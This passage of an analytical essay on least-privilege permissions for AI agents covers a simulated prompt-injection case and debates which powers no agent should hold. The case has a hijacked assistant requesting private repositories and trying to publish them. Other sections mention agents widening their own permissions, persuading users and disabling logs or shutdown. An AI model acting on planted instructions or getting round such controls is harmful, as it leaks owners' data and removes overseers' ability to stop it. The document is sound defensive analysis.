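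In the second case, the assistant is summarising issues in D when it reads a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. Each minute, it asks to read one more private repository. These requests add S to the session's properties, and their repetition increases h. The session uses 3.5 units of its budget per minute with one repository and 49.3 with eight. The remaining budget can't cover a ninth, so the issuer combines this request with the next 21 and shows the owner a single request for 22 private repositories during an issue summary. The budget then runs out, and the assistant loses access to the eight repositories after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes.

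The assistant tries twice to open a public pull request, and the ceiling blocks it both times. By the second attempt it has lost access to the private repositories, but their contents may still be in its context. The issuer therefore keeps a record of every property the session has had, and the assistant still can't add X. The budget limits how much private code the assistant can read, while the ceiling prevents it from publishing that code. With a larger budget, the assistant could read more repositories but still couldn't publish their contents.

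These figures come from a short simulation, not from an experiment with real agents, and Parkinson and colleagues chose its parameters to make the model's behaviour visible. They propose to test whether agents would respond to prices, which is not yet known. On ToolPrivBench, privilege labels mainly delayed most models' switch to powerful tools. The ceiling and the budget would work even if the agent ignored the prices, but only if all its actions must go through the issuer and every tool is labelled correctly. A tool server with its own broad token would let the agent bypass the issuer.

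Parkinson and colleagues would also let the baseline change. The system proposes adding a permission to the baseline if the assistant borrows it in most of its tasks, and removing permissions that go unused. The owner decides, because frequent use doesn't show that permanent access is safe. Even so, a series of reasonable additions could produce an excessive grant.

### Arbitrary prices

Someone has to choose a weight for each operation, and Parkinson and colleagues accept that the absolute values are arbitrary. They correctly note that platforms already rank operations by power and that the guarantees hold for any positive weights. But the budget's limit is in the same units as the weights, so changing a weight changes what the limit allows. If writing had a weight of 10 instead of 3, the careful repair would use about 246 units instead of 93. If an owner set the weight too low, the guarantee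 would still hold, but the limit would allow too much.

The researchers suggest replaying records of ordinary tasks and attacks to find prices that rarely interrupt the tasks but quickly exhaust the budget during an attack. This might work for known attacks. However, a hijacked agent could deliberately exhaust the budget to block legitimate work, or infer from the prices which resources are sensitive.

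### Work that past reading blocks

A rule based on everything a session has read will also block some legitimate tasks. Suppose the user wants to move code from a private repository to a public one. The assistant's session has U from the start and gains S when it reads the code, so the ceiling blocks it from writing the code to the public repository. Starting a new session doesn't help, because the assistant would have to read the private code again. Parkinson and colleagues say the owner would have to approve an exception, or a trusted component would have to clean the material and pass it to a separate session.

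Their rule appears stricter than it needs to be. It keeps a record of X as well as S, so an assistant that has written to a public repository can't read a private one later in the same session, even after giving up write access. Meta's rule allows this order. An agent may browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses its outward channel before opening them. Data can't leave through a channel that closed before the agent read it. Keeping a record of S but not X would permit more legitimate work, though the issuer would have to be sure that the channel had closed.

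Nobody has measured how often ordinary tasks would hit these limits. If they did so several times a day, owners would probably start approving exceptions as readily as they approve other requests.

### Harm that takes seconds

Time limits are weakest against harm that happens quickly. At the example's rates, one minute of administrator access would use about 27 units of a 600-unit budget, even with two of the trifecta's properties present. A minute is more than enough to delete a repository or copy a password. Revoking access also takes a moment, and requests already under way may still go through.

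Short leases help when an attack arrives at an unpredictable moment and exploits whatever access the agent has. Cutting write access from 20 minutes to 6 reduces by 70% the chance that the agent has it when such an attack arrives. Short leases help much less when the planted text tells the agent to request new access, as in the simulated attack, because the agent is already following the attacker's instructions when the lease begins.

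Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that any power whose misuse cannot be undone either be forbidden by the ceiling or require approval each time the agent uses it.

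## Are there capabilities that no agent should hold, and who decides?

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. If a company wants an agent to erase former customers' records, the agent gets permission to erase records. The principle doesn't help the company decide whether an agent should have that job at all, and it would allow any power, however dangerous, that some task requires.

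### Positions on full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that some agents should not exist, whatever their task. It ranks systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the output determines which of two paths the program follows, which tools it uses, and which steps it takes and when it stops. At the top, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

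Mitchell and colleagues compared benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety, using earlier research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. More autonomy can make an agent more useful, but it also increases the risks to privacy, safety and security. Below full autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes its own code and may find a way around such limits that developers didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They prefer agents that people keep some control over, including in the case of AGI.

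This argument rests on examples and does not measure how often harm occurs. In one example, from 1980, US computers falsely showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. That supports having a person check independent evidence more than it supports having a person click "approve" on the agent's own account of events.

The position also depends heavily on how it defines full autonomy. In their summary table, Mitchell and colleagues describe the top level as writing and running code, which ordinary coding agents do all day. By their fuller definition, a coding agent isn't fully autonomous while a sandbox and a narrow token constrain it. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. Under the fuller definition, the proposal would ban agents from running code without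 enforced limits, which is much easier to defend than a ban on coding agents.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as something designers choose. A highly skilled agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a simple one may run unattended all day with only a calculator. They define five levels by the user's role, and illustrate them with a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI:

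| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, approvals or help when it is stuck |
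| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it could be justified when the user's involvement would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment. The incidents of July 2026 weaken the second justification, because those agents were also supposed to be in closed environments.

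An owner has to choose permissions as well as a level. The unattended agent with a calculator can do almost no harm at level 5, but an agent with an administrator's account may be dangerous at level 4. Feng and colleagues note that the risks are similar if a single approval lets a level 4 agent do something a level 5 agent does alone.

A third position is that large enough benefits and strong enough evidence of safety can justify granting any capability. Safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe in a given setting, fit this view. Feng and colleagues propose a similar "autonomy case", in which a developer shows that an agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy. An outside body would test the agent and issue a certificate, which the developer would have to renew after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

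The evidence this position requires can be impossible to collect. Suppose that using a permission is worth 10 dollars each time and that misusing it would cost 100 million dollars (both figures are invented). The grant is worthwhile only if the probability of misuse per use is below 1 in 10 million. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 30 million uses without an incident. A proof could replace some of this experience, but only for the failures it covers. A standing prohibition on powers for which nobody can yet produce enough evidence is therefore consistent with the third position. It also settles the question before a user has to decide under a deadline.

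There is a plausible case that no agent should be able to change its own permissions, grant permissions to others, take irreversible actions on critical systems, or disable record-keeping or shutdown.

### Changing its own permissions

If an agent can edit its policy, the policy doesn't limit it. Amazon Web Services addresses this directly. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a page of advice for customers, warns against letting agents create or modify access policies and so raise their own privileges. The remedy is a separate maximum called a permission boundary. If G is the agent's grant and M is the boundary, the agent can use only

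G ∩ M.

Rewriting G therefore gains it nothing outside M, provided that it can't rewrite M as well.

Forbidding an agent to widen its own permissions is better than banning all permission changes, because a complete ban would block some useful ones. An agent that is about to read private files could make itself safer by first giving up its internet access. A company might also want an agent to remove permissions that its staff no longer use, which involves editing access policies. Under the narrower rule, that agent could edit the permissions of other accounts, but not its own or those of any account that can change the agent's permissions.

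The agent might still persuade someone else to expand its permissions. Feng and colleagues ask how to stop a misaligned agent from gradually convincing an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Microsoft advises organisations to require an extra approval for privilege changes, a safeguard that depends more on the approver's judgement than Amazon's boundary does.

### Granting permissions to others

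An agent that can pass on permissions can spread authority further than its owner expected. seL4's integrity proof therefore treats two components as one if either can pass capabilities to the other.

But forbidding agents to delegate could increase over-privilege. Suppose an agent with access to 20 files asks a second agent to summarise one of them. If the first agent can delegate, it can grant read access to that file alone. Otherwise, the owner has to set up the second agent's access in advance, probably to everything it might be asked to summarise.

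The usual compromise is that authority may only shrink as agents pass it on, which Surapani and colleagues treat as a property of any well-formed system. If the user holds the permissions H and each agent in a chain passes on a grant to the next, then

H ⊇ G₁ ⊇ G₂ ⊇ …

*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes work on "transaction tokens" that would help enforce this across a chain of agents.

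A rule that no agent may grant more permissions than it holds still leaves gaps. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can receive permissions from several others. If one gives it access to private data and another gives it a way to publish, both have followed the rule, but the receiving agent holds a combination that neither giver had. An agent could also give a thousand others permission to send one email each, which adds up to a thousand emails. Limits on combinations and on total use have to apply across all the agents that share delegated permissions, or the agents can divide a forbidden action among themselves.

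### Irreversible actions on critical systems

Most safeguards work after an action has begun. A monitor raises an alarm, an administrator revokes a token, or someone restores a backup. None of these helps if an agent has destroyed the only copy of a database or cut off a hospital's electricity.

Refusing to act can also cause irreversible harm. Power grids rely on automatic devices that disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, because waiting for a person could damage equipment or spread the failure. These devices show that requiring a person's approval isn't always safer, but they aren't a precedent for giving a language model the same control, because they follow a narrow rule that engineers can test.

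The category is also hard to define. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is erasing a customer's data at the customer's request. An owner can avoid some of the difficulty by making an action reversible before granting it. For example, an agent could be allowed to move records to a store that keeps them for 30 days, after which a separate process deletes them.

Microsoft recommends extra approval for deleting and exporting data, not a ban, and advises organisations to practise undoing an agent's mistakes. AWS tells customers to block, across the whole organisation, actions that are "never appropriate regardless of task-level permissions". This is a standing prohibition, like the ceiling in elastic least privilege, but AWS lets each customer decide which actions to block.

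Commercial practice can quickly change which capabilities are withheld from agents. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues reported that technology companies had avoided releasing agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it. A later NIST post lists buying things on Amazon among the promising uses of agents.

### Disabling records or shutdown

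Owners need records of what an agent did and a way to stop it when something goes wrong. Even at level 5, Feng and colleagues keep the activity log and an emergency off-switch. An agent that can disable either one can hide its other mistakes or make them last longer, so prohibiting that ability protects the rest of the policy.

Deleting logs or delaying a shutdown is sometimes legitimate, but neither requires an agent to control its own records or shutdown. An agent that manages storage may need to delete old logs, and someone may have to remove a password that a log captured by accident. The agent can send its own log to a system where it can add entries but not change or remove them, and a person or a separate program can handle deletions. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could damage the data, but the surrounding software can finish or undo the current step and then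 cancel the agent's credentials without its cooperation.

Microsoft advises organisations to build a fast shutdown that cancels credentials and to test it regularly. Once the EU AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems apply, those systems must record events automatically, and the people overseeing them must be able to interrupt them. The law doesn't specifically forbid giving an agent permission to delete a log, but an owner who gave that permission might find it hard to show that the records were complete.

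Denying an agent control over its own log and off-switch is the strongest candidate of the four prohibitions, because it usually has few drawbacks. The first two are also sound when they forbid only an increase in authority. A universal list of forbidden irreversible actions would either rule out a lot of ordinary work or be too vague to enforce, so someone has to decide which ones to forbid for each system.

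### Passing on only what the user holds

When an agent makes a request to a service, the service may not be able to tell whose agent it is, or even that it is an agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to check. It extends OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another provider:

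1. The user signs in with an identity provider, such as an employer's login service.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider, which gives it an identity of its own.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both identities and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
4. The agent presents the token to a service, which checks the signatures, the limits and whether the user has withdrawn the permission.

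The token can also describe the agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a video assessment it can't process, and the agent recommends a diagnosis from the text alone. A token showing that the agent could only read text would have let the portal flag the video for a person to review.

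A signed token proves that the user agreed to the delegation, but the service also has to check that the user had the right to delegate. It should allow only actions that both the token and the user's own permissions cover. AWS describes this check for agents that reach services through its gateway. The gateway may have broad access, but the services behind it can still apply the user's own limits, so a junior accountant who isn't allowed to see the directors' salaries can't use an agent to read them.

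This protects the owner of the salary data because the owner has already decided what the accountant may see, but it doesn't protect people whose interests aren't reflected in H. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details without the consent of the people involved. Suppose Alice has a recording of a call with Bob and an account where she can post it. Both permissions are in H, so she can delegate both, and every check succeeds although nobody asked Bob. Bob could use the token to help prove afterwards that Alice's agent published the call, but the token wouldn't have prevented the publication.

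Many of a user's rights rest on the assumption that a person will exercise them at human speed. A salesperson who is allowed to email any customer can write to a few dozen a day, while an agent with the same right could write to all of them in minutes. An agent limited to its user's rights could therefore still do more harm than the user realistically could.

### When the parties disagree

The simplest way to resolve disagreements is to give each party a veto. If U, O and D are the actions that the user, the deploying organisation and the developer accept, the agent may take only those in

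U ∩ O ∩ D.

This settles the two conflicts that Surapani and colleagues describe. The agent refuses when a user asks for something the organisation forbids, and it also refuses to use a tool that the organisation provides but the user has no right to use.

Vetoes work less well when a refusal harms someone. If a customer asks a company's agent to erase her data and the company wants to keep it, the company's veto stands unless the law gives her a right to erasure. The parties also have unequal influence. Developers choose the defaults, which many owners never change, and employees often have to accept whatever agent their employer provides.

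Organisations still need someone to decide what an agent may do. Microsoft recommends that each agent have a named owner and a written statement of what it may do and why. Enterprise Security Tech quotes a commentator, Surace, who wants a person to sign off on what each agent can do, which systems it can touch and "what risks it is allowed to take". This makes it clear whom to hold responsible, but the person who signs may be accepting risks on behalf of people who know nothing about the agent.

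Some outsiders, such as a company that runs a website, can refuse an agent's requests. South and colleagues' tokens would let the company admit agents that act for verified people while excluding anonymous ones. Bob has no such control over a recording on Alice's computer. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest an agent's actions afterwards, which is useful for a wrong payment but can't make a published conversation private again. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose wouldn't help Bob much either, because they show how far an agent involves its user. An agent that asks Alice before it posts the call could qualify for a cautious level without asking Bob.

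Owners can reasonably decide about losses that only they would bear. When outsiders would bear the loss, some limits have to come from a source the owner can't overrule, such as the law, the outsiders' own access controls or restrictions built in by the developer.

### What official guidance requires

The main guidance on agents' permissions from NIST, Singapore and OWASP is advisory. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues set out a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments. Their questions included how an organisation can apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and how to make its logs tamper-proof. The project would start with agents inside organisations and leave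 agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and still invites more. (The page uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) The page does not list the planned practice guide among its documents. In the interim, the *Back to the Future* post advises fitting agents' permissions to "business value and risk tolerance" and not relying too heavily on human approval.

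In January 2026, Singapore published a framework for organisations that deploy agents, and Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records a revision in May. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it guidance. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts as assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

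OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common security flaws, released a list for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list, and OWASP says more than 100 experts contributed to it. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list adds a principle of "least agency", under which an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for "safe, bounded tasks". This extends least privilege from permissions to autonomy, but someone must first decide whether a task is safe.

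The table compares what each source offers an owner who has to choose a grant.

| Source | Status | Help with choosing a grant |
|---|---|---|
| NIST concept paper | Draft for comment | Asks how to establish least privilege |
| NIST blog post | Advice | Fit permissions to business value and risk tolerance |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Assess and limit risks before deployment |
| OWASP's list | Advice | Give the minimum autonomy for safe, bounded tasks |
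| AWS | Company advice | Start with no permissions, add what the task requires, and compare with usage logs |
| Microsoft | Company advice | State the agent's purpose, and build roles around the smallest useful units of work |

Amazon and Microsoft provide the most practical procedures, but both assume that the agent should do the task. Singapore and NIST come closer to asking whether it should, since an assessment of risk or business value could lead an organisation to decide against it. However, NIST's phrase refers to the organisation's own tolerance for risk, and an organisation may tolerate a risk that Bob would not.
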